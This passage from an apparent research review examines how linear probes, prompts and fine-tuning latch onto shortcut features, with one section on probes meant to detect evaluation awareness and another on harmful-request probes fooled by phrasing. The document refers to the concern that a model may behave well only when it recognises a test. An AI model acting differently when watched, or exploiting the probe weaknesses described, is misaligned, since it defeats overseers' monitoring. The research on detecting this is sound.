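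Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, give the general form of this bias. They rewrite the penalty on the weights as

*v*₁²/λ₁ + *v*₂²/λ₂ + …

where λ is the variance of the activations along a direction and *v* is how much the score changes when the activations move one standard deviation that way. A direction with a variance of 9 costs a ninth as much as one with a variance of 1 for the same effect on the score. Probes therefore favour whatever makes activations vary most, under light and heavy penalties alike.

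Whitening rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, which removes this preference. Holstege and colleagues tried it on bird photographs in which the background was the shortcut, and accuracy in the worst of the four cells rose by 13.5 percentage points. Scaling each coordinate separately, a common preparation step, did worse than leaving the activations alone. On a text task in which the shortcut was a negation word, whitening made no significant difference. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a model may need it to do the task.

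Those training sets also contained some conflict cases. With perfect confounding, whitening can change which feature is larger, but it can't identify the one the developer wants. Suppose the activations within each class have a standard deviation of 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. After rescaling, **a** = (3, 0) becomes (1, 0) and **b** = (1, 2) becomes (0.33, 2). Code is now the larger feature, with a squared length of about 4.1 against 1.

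The other assumption is that the features' effects add up. Real Spanish code probably violates it, because keywords such as "return" stay in English and only comments and names can be Spanish. Suppose Spanish shifts the first coordinate by 2 in code and by 4 in prose, which still averages 3. The averages for Spanish code and English prose are then (1.5, 1) and (−2.5, −1), and the probe's weights are still (4, 2). But Spanish prose now scores 6 and English code scores 2, so the probe outputs X whenever a passage is Spanish, code, or both.

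The margin in the feature-strength study averages over the two conflict cells, so this interaction cancels out. The log-odds for language are proportional to 6 on the Spanish prose and −2 on the English code, which average to 2, as before. The same cancellation happens for any four cell averages, so the formula gives a pair's average margin even when the features interact. Additivity matters for predicting each conflict cell separately. It also matters for giving a feature a single strength, which requires **a** to have the same length against every partner.

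### How well the prediction fits the measurements

In the feature-strength study, activation differences roughly matched feature strengths for mean-pooled probes, even for odd features such as capital letters, leetspeak and a planted random string. The match was inexact partly because features interact and strength grows with the square of the difference.

Averaging over tokens explains why a planted string is weak for a probe. Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and the string takes up 8 of them. If the string shifts those 8 activations as much as Spanish shifts all 200, its average shift is only 1/25 as large and its strength is (1/25)², or 1/625. A fine-tuned model can learn to detect the string instead, which may be why planted marks work so much better as shortcuts in fine-tuning. The number of affected tokens does not explain everything, however, since filling a passage with false sentences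 barely made lying stronger for the probe.

The layer also matters, since each layer has its own activations and therefore its own **a** and **b**. Most features kept about the same rank at every depth, but a few moved sharply:

| Feature | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Relatively strong | Much weaker | Near the top |
| Argumentative structure | Weak | Near the top | Weak |
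| Lying, sycophancy, AI self-reference | Among the weakest | Among the weakest | Among the weakest |

The pattern for language would make sense if the middle layers represent more abstract properties of a text, though the study didn't test this. If so, a probe for argumentative structure should do best in the middle layers when language is the competing feature. But a developer would need conflict cases to find out which layer works, and could add those cases to the training data instead of choosing a layer. No layer seems promising for lying and sycophancy. The results for harmful advice and refusal varied more.

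A decision-token probe follows the same geometry at a single token. Activation differences at that token had a rank correlation of 0.85 with fine-tuning strengths, compared with 0.63 for differences averaged over the passage. The pattern also held in three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their decision-token probes correlated with the small Qwen model's fine-tuning ranking at 0.86 to 0.89, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for their mean-pooled probes.

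This is probably because fine-tuning also acts through the decision token. The model turns its activations there into scores for X and Y, and the training loss depends on those scores. By that point, the model may also have picked up a single planted string from anywhere in the passage. But even a decision-token probe works with fixed activations, whereas fine-tuning can enlarge the difference a feature makes. The researchers could not establish the cause of the remaining gap.

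### Evaluation or just benchmark format?

Studies of existing datasets provide a check that does not rely on passages written for the experiment. One such study concerns evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. Researchers want to detect it because a model that recognises tests might behave well only during them. They often train a probe to separate benchmark questions from real users' requests. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid format, such as four lettered options, so format and purpose are confounded.

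Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, filled in the two missing cells. For deployment prompts in benchmark format, a language model rewrote users' requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. For evaluation prompts in free form, Devbunova took opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The standard probe was trained on the two usual cells and the balanced probe on all four, using the last-token activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the shares of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation:

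| Prompts | Purpose | Format | Standard probe | Balanced probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines of dialogues | Evaluation | Free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Deployment | Free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten users' requests | Deployment | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe classified prompts by format in both conflict cells. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two training sets. Tone can't either, because the probe flagged almost none of the requests rewritten in formal academic language without the benchmark format. Choosing another layer would not have solved the problem, since the error on rewritten requests was between 94% and 95% in all five layers Devbunova reports, from layer 8 to layer 31.

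The balanced probe's success is harder to interpret. Both deployment cells come from the same collection of user chats, so the probe may have learned to recognise the topics in that collection. The dialogue lines are also a weak stand-in for an evaluation, because an opening line on its own contains no test question and calling it deployment is hardly a mistake. These lines were shorter than the other prompts, which gave the balanced probe another possible cue. Its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so the 7.2% doesn't show how it would do on a new benchmark.

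Llama may represent being under test even though the standard probe failed. Devbunova does not rule this out, and other evidence is mixed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe without using benchmark questions. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator, and averaged the differences in activations. They then tested the resulting direction on real chats and on prompts from an honesty benchmark. In each of six models, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was above 0.7 at the best layer. AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen real chat and benchmark prompt in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5.

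That is some evidence of a representation, but the chats and the benchmark prompts also differ in style. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) shows that surface form alone separates most evaluation prompts from deployment prompts on another widely used test set. A direction with no information about evaluation could therefore reproduce much of the published scores.

Noël also combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing real use, always around identical task text. Directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Directions from different wordings had a similarity of only 0.37. This is expected because subtracting averages captures everything that differs between the two sets of prompts, so the weights reflect the wording as well as the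 concept. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all wordings, so models may still have a shared representation of evaluation. Noël criticizes only the method and doesn't claim that models lack such a representation.

Another approach is to ask the model directly whether a prompt is an evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 32 open models with Devbunova's prompts, and the best AUC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491. It recognised evaluation prompts in benchmark format but also classified nearly all deployment prompts in that format as evaluations. Its answers contain the same error as the standard probe, so it is unclear whether the model distinguishes purpose from format at all.

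### Harmful requests and harmful-looking requests

Probes that detect harmful requests show the same weakness, but here there is better evidence that the models have the concept. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last token's activations in the last layer to separate malicious prompts from ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources, but they caught between 0% and 43% of malicious prompts when tested on two unfamiliar sets.

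A classifier that only counts words and short phrases did about as well on the familiar sources, typically with over 95% accuracy. The probes may therefore have had no need to represent harm. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". These are conflict cases, because the content is harmless but the phrasing still matches the malicious training prompts. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions to remove that phrasing as well. On prompts derived from the malicious set AdvBench, the probes gave the correct label at these rates:

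| Model | Original (harmful) | Harmful content replaced | Replaced and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

Across four malicious sets and two sets of ordinary instructions, accuracy on the harmless versions ranged from 8% to 37%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes rely on instruction patterns, such as the way malicious prompts in these sets phrase a request, and on trigger words. The probes flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, as malicious 40% to 80% of the time. Logistic regression and a small neural network, which they tested on only one model, did almost as badly as the original probes on the harmless versions. Using an earlier layer did not restore accuracy on unfamiliar malicious prompts.

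The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe that labels every unfamiliar prompt harmless would also score near 100% on the paraphrases. The probes' failure to catch unfamiliar malicious prompts suggests that they do something like this. Testing the probes on paraphrased harmful requests would help separate the two explanations. The low accuracy on the unparaphrased versions is stronger evidence, although some word swaps produce strange requests whose remaining context may still sound suspicious.

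When Wang and colleagues asked the same three models whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of prompts in each dataset. The models evidently had the information, but the probes did not use it. However, this test used the original prompts and not the harmless rewrites, so a model that relied on phrasing or trigger words could also have done well.

High accuracy doesn't prove that a probe has learned the intended concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) explain that if the activations contain no linearly readable information about a concept, accuracy is poor and the developer notices, but if the probe learns something correlated with the concept, accuracy can stay high. They demonstrated this in an image model by training a probe for a concept such as "horse" and collecting pictures without horses that it mistook for horses.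 They then trained a new probe to separate these mistakes from other pictures without horses. Across 148 concepts, the new probes identified the real concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes, even though their training data contained no real examples of it.

Better training data can make a probe detect more than vocabulary. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on 450 prompts in which alarming words occur in both classes. For example, "kill" appears in questions about both processes and people. The probes for four models reached AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on held-out types of prompt, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. The activations therefore contained usable information about harm that simple text patterns did not provide.

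The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on prompts from other sources, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, up to 3% of ordinary instructions, and 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In the training data, particular alarming words no longer predicted harm, but sounding harmful in general apparently still did.

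## Can a prompt alone steer a model that is not retrained?

Instead of training a probe, a developer can name the intended feature in a prompt. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiment on how well this works. Newer models have long since replaced the two it tested, but its design still allows a direct comparison of several prompting methods.

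### Sixteen ambiguous examples

Each prompt contained eight texts labelled 1 and eight labelled 0, followed by an unlabelled text. Two features fitted the labels equally well. In one pairing, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the model could go by sentiment or by subject. The unlabelled text was always a conflict case, such as a positive restaurant review. Si and colleagues used 1,200 conflict cases per pairing and averaged the results over three random draws of examples.

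They covered four types of task. Each had a default feature, which the original dataset's labels record, and several alternatives that could also serve as the intended feature:

| Task | Default feature | Some alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment analysis | Positive or negative | Film or restaurant, length, final punctuation |
| Toxicity detection | Toxic or not | Gender, race or religion mentioned, length |
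| Natural language inference | Whether one sentence implies another | Genre, word overlap, negation |
| Question answering | Whether the answer is yes or no | Question word, word overlap, passage length |

Their measure is *h*-accuracy. For a feature *h*, it is the share of conflict cases in which the model's answer *f*(*x*) matches the label *h*(*x*) that the feature calls for:

*h*-accuracy = (conflict cases with *f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)) / (all conflict cases)

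With two labels, every answer matches exactly one of the two features, so their *h*-accuracies add up to 100%. On the Spanish-code task, a model that classifies by language would score 100% for language and 0% for code. A score of 50% is ambiguous, because a model that gives every text the same label also gets 50%. Si and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by correcting for each model's overall bias toward one label.

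Both models were versions of OpenAI's GPT-3. Davinci was a base model, trained only to predict text, while Text-Davinci-002 was further trained to follow instructions. With no hint about the task, both usually classified reviews by sentiment. Text-Davinci-002 followed final punctuation in only 0.9% of cases where it conflicted with sentiment. In the feature-strength study, by contrast, fine-tuned models readily used marks that occur once in a passage, though the two studies also used different models and texts.

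On natural language inference, the base model classified by genre in 88.5% of the cases where genre and implication conflicted, while the instruction-tuned model classified by implication in 65.9% of them. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have included similar tasks. Neither model clearly favored one feature on toxicity.

### Four kinds of hint

Si and colleagues then tried four changes to the prompt, one at a time. They replaced the labels 1 and 0 with meaningful words, such as "short" and "long" when length was the intended feature. They added an instruction that named the feature and matched each label to a value. They added a stock explanation after each example, for instance that the answer is 1 because the review ends with an exclamation mark, so that the model would write a similar explanation before its own answer. Finally, they replaced half of the 16 examples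 with counterexamples, which they call disambiguating examples.

The table gives the average *h*-accuracy for the intended feature without a hint and the change in percentage points with each hint. The averages for the default feature leave out sentiment analysis, where the models hardly needed steering.

| | Base, toward default | Instruction-tuned, toward default | Base, toward alternative | Instruction-tuned, toward alternative |
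|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Disambiguating examples | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

The base model barely benefited from instructions. Instructions to use the alternative feature lowered its accuracy by 2.4 points but raised the instruction-tuned model's by 24.2 points, from 30.5% to 54.7%. Even then, the instruction-tuned model followed the wrong feature in almost half of the conflict cases. Explanations worked best, raising its accuracy to 64.3%.

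Surprisingly, label words and instructions helped this model slightly more than disambiguating examples did, even though eight of the 16 examples in each disambiguated prompt contradicted the shortcut. Si and colleagues suggest that models may learn in context partly by recognising a familiar task instead of working out a rule from the examples. A label word such as "fiction" would identify the task at once.

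### Why some features resist every hint

The averages hide large differences between features. These are the instruction-tuned model's *h*-accuracies for four alternative features:

| Intended feature | Competing feature | No hint | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Disambiguating examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film or restaurant | Sentiment | 7.6% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 73.6% | 99.3% |
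| Genre | Implication | 34.1% | 96.6% | 75.8% | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| Word overlap | Implication | 39.2% | 36.1% | 35.4% | 42.3% | 51.9% |
| Final punctuation | Sentiment | 0.9% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 49.5% | 2.0% |

Si and colleagues conclude that prompts work best when the model has only a weak preference between the features or already favours the intended one. For toxicity, where the model had no clear preference, an instruction raised the average score for the alternative features from 54.1% to 77.0%.

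The individual features fit this pattern less well. The model strongly preferred sentiment to subject, but an instruction almost completely reversed this. Its preference for implication over word overlap was much weaker, yet no hint raised overlap clearly above 50%. Genre and overlap competed with the same feature from similar starting points, so something else must explain the difference between them. Si and colleagues suspect that features like overlap are harder for a model to recognise. To detect overlap, the model has to check whether every word of one sentence also appears in the other, whereas it can recognise genre from the text's vocabulary and subject.

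The wording of the hints may also have contributed to the failures. The label words for genre included "government" and "fiction", but for overlap they were only "yes" and "no" after the question "Overlap?", the same two answers used for implication. In one instruction about length, the question was whether a review was longer than 40 words, but the label 1 was for shorter reviews. Poor wording can't explain everything, though, because disambiguating examples, which contain no such wording, also failed for overlap and punctuation.

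### Evidence from newer text models

There appears to be no direct replication of this experiment on text models from 2025 or 2026. Several related studies cover parts of it.

Lamb and colleagues provide the closest comparison. They tested models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on natural language inference, with genre as the shortcut. As a baseline, they gave models four examples and an instruction to focus on a particular feature, without retraining them. When the instruction named genre and the test texts came from new genres, the models couldn't have known which label belonged to which genre. But their scores fell as the label assigned to the genre matched the correct inference label less often, which suggests that they were still judging whether one text implied the other.

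This looks much worse than the 75.8% that GPT-3 achieved for genre with an instruction. But Si and colleagues stated in their instruction which label went with which genre. Lamb and colleagues left the model to infer that from the examples, and their labels were the ordinary names of the inference relations, which suggest that the task is about implication. Naming a feature may not be enough without also specifying in the prompt how the feature maps onto the labels.

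Label words can also steer a model strongly in the wrong direction. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) reversed the labels in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labeled NEG and negative ones POS. After eight such examples, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed the reversed labels on only 52% to 53% of test reviews in two datasets. A longer prompt might have completed the reversal, since one reversed example lowered accuracy on the original labels by 5 to 10 points and eight lowered it by more than 40. A developer who steers by examples should at least avoid label words that match the shortcut.

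More examples don't help if they are also confounded. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, filled prompts with the longest texts of one class and the shortest of the other. Models then did worse on test texts whose length didn't match the examples of their class. This bias generally appeared at around eight examples and grew with more. In some cases, an average length difference of about three words between the classes was enough to cause it.

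Schoch and Ji also used examples to counter a shortcut. They first gave Llama 3 a length bias by fine-tuning it on 200 texts in which length correlated with the label. They then reduced the bias by putting 16 examples with the opposite correlation in the prompt. To do this, a developer has to know what the shortcut is and have examples that conflict with it.

A plain warning requires only the knowledge. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* tested this on the extraction of facts about patients' lives, where models tended to infer drug use from mentions of alcohol or smoking. With no examples in the prompt, Llama-70B made this mistake in 66.2% of the cases with alcohol use. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) reports how far each change to the prompt reduced it:

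| Prompt | False reports of drug use |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 66.2% |
| More examples | 45.5% |
| Warning not to assume drug use without evidence | 40.7% |
| Request to reason step by step | 33.8% |

Step-by-step reasoning resembles the explanations that worked best for the instruction-tuned GPT-3, because in both cases the model writes its evidence before its answer. Step-by-step reasoning was still wrong in a third of cases.

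Models can also disregard an instruction when examples contradict it. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) cites work by Camassa and Shiller in which models stopped following an instruction after repeated contradictory examples and continued the pattern instead. Scores on standard capability tests were poor predictors of which models would do this. Confounded examples are a milder problem because they are compatible with an instruction that names the intended feature.

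### Which cues can a prompt reach?

The most systematic recent test uses vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, built images in which each cue shows a different object. For example, a photograph of a clock might have the word "dog" written across it. The model had to pick one of 16 objects, and its answer showed which cue it had used. The main test used no labelled examples, so it measured the models' existing preferences rather than preferences learned from confounded data.

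For each cue, Gavrikov and colleagues ran an automated search for the most effective prompt, starting from a hand-written one, and tested the best prompt on objects that the search had not used. They also trained linear probes on every layer to measure how well each cue's object could be read from the activations. The first three percentage columns show how often Google's Gemma-4-12B followed the target cue. The last shows the best probe accuracy for that type of cue across four models.

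| Target cue | Neutral prompt | Best prompt | Five examples | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written word | 6.6% | 98.7% | 39.1% | 96–99% |
| Right half of the image | 27.8% | 100% | 45.8% | 96–99% |
| Object in front | 51.9% | 75.7% | 52.6% | At most 86% |
| Object behind | 48.1% | 68.1% | 47.3% | At most 86% |
| Fine detail | 55.9% | 66.7% | 57.7% | At most 72% |
| Blue colour channel | 13.1% | 17.9% | 14.0% | At most 49% |

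A prompt reversed the model's strong preference against the written word. Prompts had much less effect on its choice between the objects in front and behind, even though it had almost no preference there to begin with. The rule about weak preferences predicts the opposite. How easily a probe can read the cue is a better guide to how well prompts work, and it would also fit the suspicion that GPT-3 had trouble recognising word overlap. However, Si and colleagues didn't measure readability, and they note that extractability isn't straightforward to apply to in-context learning.

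Readability is not a complete explanation either. The probe's 86% accuracy, compared with about 6% for random guessing among 16 objects, means that it can usually identify both overlapping objects. The model may encode what the two objects are and still not reliably connect "in front" with the right one. The evidence is also only a correlation across seven types of conflict.

Larger models were easier to steer on average. The best prompts' success rate for the object in front rose from 53.1% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 to 74.5% with the 27-billion-parameter version. For the green colour channel, the rate hardly changed, going from 49.5% to 48.0%.

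Even neutral changes in a prompt's wording can also shift a model's preference. Gavrikov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B with ten neutral wordings that mentioned no cue. The model favoured the depicted object over the written word under every wording, but the strength of that preference ranged from 68.8% to 99.0%. A developer who compares two prompts should therefore check that a gain isn't just the effect of rephrasing.

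The five examples did little to steer models toward the target cue, even though all five were conflict cases whose answers followed it. Sometimes they created a bias unrelated to the target. In the smaller Gemma-4-E4B, examples meant to steer toward the bottom of the image raised the bottom's share of answers from 51.1% to 95.4%, but examples meant to steer toward the top lowered the top's share from 48.9% to 4.6%.

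Gavrikov and colleagues asked the models to state the rule behind the examples. When the rule was based on colour, detail or depth, the models almost never identified it. When it was based on the written word, they stated it correctly in at least 74% of cases but followed it in fewer than half. A model that can state the rule therefore won't necessarily follow it.

### Learned tokens in place of words

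If words can't reach a cue, a developer can train part of the input instead. Gavrikov and colleagues added 32 "steering tokens" to the image. These are vectors of numbers that the model processes together with the pieces of the image, and training adjusts only them while the model's weights stay fixed. For each conflict image, the loss is

−log *p*ₜ − λ log (Σ *p*꜀)

where *p*ₜ is the probability of the target cue's object, the sum runs over all objects in the image, and λ is usually 5. The first term rewards the target, and the second penalises the model for naming an object that isn't there.

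In Qwen3.5-9B, the tokens raised the share of answers naming the object in front to 99.3% and the object behind to 97.3%, compared with 68.4% and 63.2% for the best prompts. The gain was smaller for some other cues, with answers following the green channel 86.2% of the time and the blue channel only 29.7%. The tokens failed completely for amplitude, the strength of an image's wave patterns without their positions. For some of these cues, another model started naming objects that were not in the image until the researchers raised λ, which weakened the steering.

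With the trained tokens, a frozen model can use some cues that no tested prompt made it use. But training each set of tokens uses up to 320,000 conflict images labeled for the target cue, which a developer with only confounded data doesn't have.

### How learning from a prompt differs from fine-tuning

The same examples can have different effects in a prompt and in fine-tuning. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), Confavreux, Singh and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with the nonsense labels "Baz" and "Rud". If each pair is a point on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels. The model received up to 200 examples per label, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data in the same order.

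In-context learning and fine-tuning gave similar accuracy on new pairs but produced different errors. In context, the model tended to answer according to which number was larger, a rule that corresponds to a line at 45 degrees. When the true line was at 30 or 60 degrees, the line that best fit its answers shifted toward 45. The shift was smaller with fine-tuning. This is consistent with the results for GPT-3, since a model that relies more on familiar rules in context would also tend to rely on a familiar feature such as sentiment.

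The order of examples in a prompt can itself become a shortcut. When the labels "Baz" and "Rud" strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair the label that came next in the pattern, regardless of the numbers. A prompt that alternates Spanish code with English prose could fail the same way, with the model using neither code nor language. Si and colleagues shuffled their examples, which guards against this.

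Confavreux and colleagues also compared the activations at the last token. After fine-tuning, the middle-layer activations fell into two opposite groups, one for each label. With in-context learning, the activations kept more of the differences between individual inputs. LoRA caused a milder collapse into two groups.

A prompted model that keeps these differences might be easier to redirect to another feature later, since it would still have the information. But Confavreux and colleagues didn't test confounded features or show that the collapse causes the different errors. Fine-tuning on Spanish code and English prose could preserve both features, because both predict the label, or only the one the model learned to use.

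## Does naming the intended feature during fine-tuning work?

A developer who has only confounded data can name the intended feature in the training prompt, for instance by asking the model to classify passages by whether they contain code. The labels still fit both the intended feature and the shortcut, but the prompt identifies which one the developer intends. Whether this is enough depends on when the trained model has to use the intended feature.

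A monitor has to use the intended feature only when the prompt names it, because the developer writes every prompt the monitor receives and can keep the training wording in deployment. A chat assistant has to use the intended feature even when the prompt doesn't name it, because users write their own prompts and won't mention shortcuts in its training data.

These two aims are easy to confuse because the training for each can look identical. A model may learn to base its answer on code when the prompt asks about code, but still base it on language when the prompt asks only for X or Y. To find out whether this has happened, researchers have to test the trained model both with and without the prompt that names the feature.

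### With the prompt in place

The feature-strength study tested explicit prompting, in which the training or classification prompt names the intended feature. For density of numbers, the prompt starts with an instruction to classify the passage by how many specific figures it uses and to ignore every other property. It then defines the two answers: X for a text with several concrete numbers, percentages, dates or the like, and Y for a text with essentially none. The passage follows, then a request for a single letter.

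The experiments with vision-language models showed that even a neutral rewording can shift a model's preference. The researchers therefore compared each prompt that named a feature with a prompt of the same form that named none. They did this for both features in each of the 663 pairs, for a total of 1,326 conditions.

Naming a feature moved the fine-tuned model toward it in the large majority of these conditions. It usually did so even when the named feature had been losing, which is the case developers care about. But the shift isn't always large enough for the named feature to win. Suppose a model follows language over code by 5 nats under the neutral prompt, and naming code shifts it by 3 nats. The model still follows language by 2 nats, so it gives the label for language a probability of 88%.

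Some features became weaker when the prompt named them, especially some of the strongest. The researchers attribute this to a feature like leetspeak already being so strong that it has little room to gain and can only weaken. Log-odds have no upper limit in principle, but the measured margins deviated from a straight line for very large differences, so a practical ceiling is plausible. The loss matters little in practice, since a developer has no reason to name an intended feature that already dominates.

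The researchers don't state outright whether the naming prompt stayed in place for the conflict cases. It probably did, since they describe a single prompt for each condition and report no test in which a model trained with the naming prompt then received a neutral one. If so, the results are encouraging for monitors but provide no evidence about what the model does once the prompt is removed.

Naming probably helps because it leaves less for training to change. On a single example, training pushes the log-odds toward the correct label with strength 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that label. Before fine-tuning, a model given a neutral prompt can only guess between X and Y, so *p* and the push are both about 0.5. If the naming prompt already raises *p* to 0.95 through the intended feature, the push is only 0.05, and training strengthens the shortcut far less.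 This would work only for features the model can recognise from a description, which may be why naming succeeded even for lying in a 27-billion-parameter model.

### Why probes hardly respond

Naming the intended feature had almost no effect on the mean-pooled probe. A language model processes text from left to right, so an instruction after the passage could not affect its activations. The researchers therefore put the instruction first, where it could affect every token of the passage. Even there, it barely changed the activations on the passage or the probe's preference.

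In the earlier example, the activation difference had a squared length of 9 for language and 5 for code. For the probe to switch to code, naming code would have had to lengthen code's activation difference by more than a third, from about 2.24 to over 3, without changing the one for language. Naming evidently changes the model's answer but not much about how the model represents the passage.

A probe on the decision token might respond better, because its activations come from the point where the model is about to answer. This is a guess, since the reported result for naming is based on activations averaged over the passage.

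### Training a model to follow the name

Explicit prompting relies on the model's existing ability to follow instructions about features. Lamb and colleagues train that ability directly, with a method they call Focus Instruction Tuning. Some training examples include an instruction to focus on a feature, ignore one, or do both, and others include no such instruction. The correct label depends on the instruction.

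Lamb and colleagues illustrate this with a question about age stereotypes. An old man is helping a much younger man remember details about a party, and the model is asked who has trouble remembering things. If the instruction is to use only the context or to ignore age, the correct answer is the younger man. If the instruction is to focus on age, the training label is the old man, the stereotypical answer.

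In general, the label is the true one when the instruction names the intended feature, excludes the shortcut or is absent. When the instruction is to focus on the shortcut, the label is the one that goes with the shortcut's value. Training then minimises the average of

−log *p*(*y*_focus | *I*, *I*_focus, *x*)

where *x* is the input, *I* is the ordinary task instruction, *I*_focus is the instruction about features and *y*_focus is the label that fits it. This is the usual fine-tuning loss, with labels that change with the instruction.

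The method needs conflict cases in the training data. Applied to the Spanish-code task, it would use these labels:

| Passage | Focus on code, or ignore language | Focus on language |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish code | X | X |
| English prose | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | Y | X |
| English code | X | Y |

In the first two rows, the label is the same whatever the instruction, so a model trained only on those rows could ignore the instruction and still fit every label. The label depends on the instruction only in the last two rows, and confounded data contain no passages of that kind.

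In their controlled experiments, Lamb and colleagues made the two features fully independent. Their main task was again natural language inference, which has three labels, with genre as the shortcut. They set the predictivity of genre to 1/3, so two thirds of the training examples were conflict cases. A developer with that much balanced data would have little need to steer, because genre would not help the model predict the label during ordinary fine-tuning. The method is useful because it lets a user choose the feature in words later.

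On familiar genres, the models followed instructions to judge implication or to go by genre with very high accuracy, even on test sets where genre matched the label 90% or only 10% of the time. On texts from new genres, they scored over 80% when instructed to judge implication or ignore genre. They scored poorly when instructed to go by the new genre, since training hadn't linked it to a label, but their answers still changed with the instruction.

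A model trained on the same texts and labels without the instructions did much worse, which shows that the models trained with instructions used them. This result is weaker evidence of how the method compares with a good alternative, because the model without instructions was given different labels for the same kind of text with nothing to explain the difference.

A stronger result comes from questions about social stereotypes. Lamb and colleagues trained models on six kinds of bias, such as gender bias, and tested them on three others that had not appeared in any training instruction. Accuracy was about as high on the new kinds as on the old ones. They had relaxed the requirement of strict independence for this dataset, which came from an existing benchmark. But all nine biases share the same question format and the same notion of a stereotyped answer, so the result doesn't show that the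 models would follow an instruction about sycophancy or hedging.

The skill doesn't seem to depend on exact wording. Accuracy hardly changed when Lamb and colleagues replaced the training instructions with paraphrases from ChatGPT. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 0.8 percentage points after training. A developer could therefore train a model once on features with plenty of balanced data and then name other features as needed. These experiments don't show whether such a model would still follow the instructions after fine-tuning on a new, fully confounded dataset.

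### When the prompt disappears

AmbiMath, an arithmetic task from Gao and colleagues, separates the two aims most directly. Its training examples, such as the numbers 15 and 19 with the answer 17, fit both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". The training instruction is to derive the output from the first number and ignore the second. It leaves out the operation, so the model still has to learn "add 2" from the examples.

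On a test pair such as *f*(17, 5), the correct answer is 19 if the developer intended the first number and 3 if the developer intended the second.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with and without the instruction, and then tested each model with and without it. They also varied how the instruction described the number. The first number always appears in Chinese numerals and the second in English words, so "the first parameter" and "the Chinese parameter" refer to the same number. These are the percentages of test answers that matched the intended rule:

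| Instruction in training | Instruction at test | First | Second | Chinese | English | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 65.3 | 34.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 | 50 |
| No | Yes | 69.5 | 36.8 | 52.1 | 34.7 | 48 |
| Yes | No | 54.2 | 51.6 | 56.3 | 36.8 | 50 |
| Yes | Yes | 76.0 | 81.1 | 57.2 | 76.3 | 73 |

The average is the most useful measure here because it cancels out the model's own preference for the first number. A model that ignores the instruction and always gives the same one of the two answers averages 50%, and one that always follows the intended rule averages 100%.

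Naming the number only during training left the average at 50%. Accuracy fell from 65.3% to 54.2% for the first number and rose from 34.7% to 51.6% for the second. Naming made the model's preferences more even but didn't reliably steer them toward the intended number.

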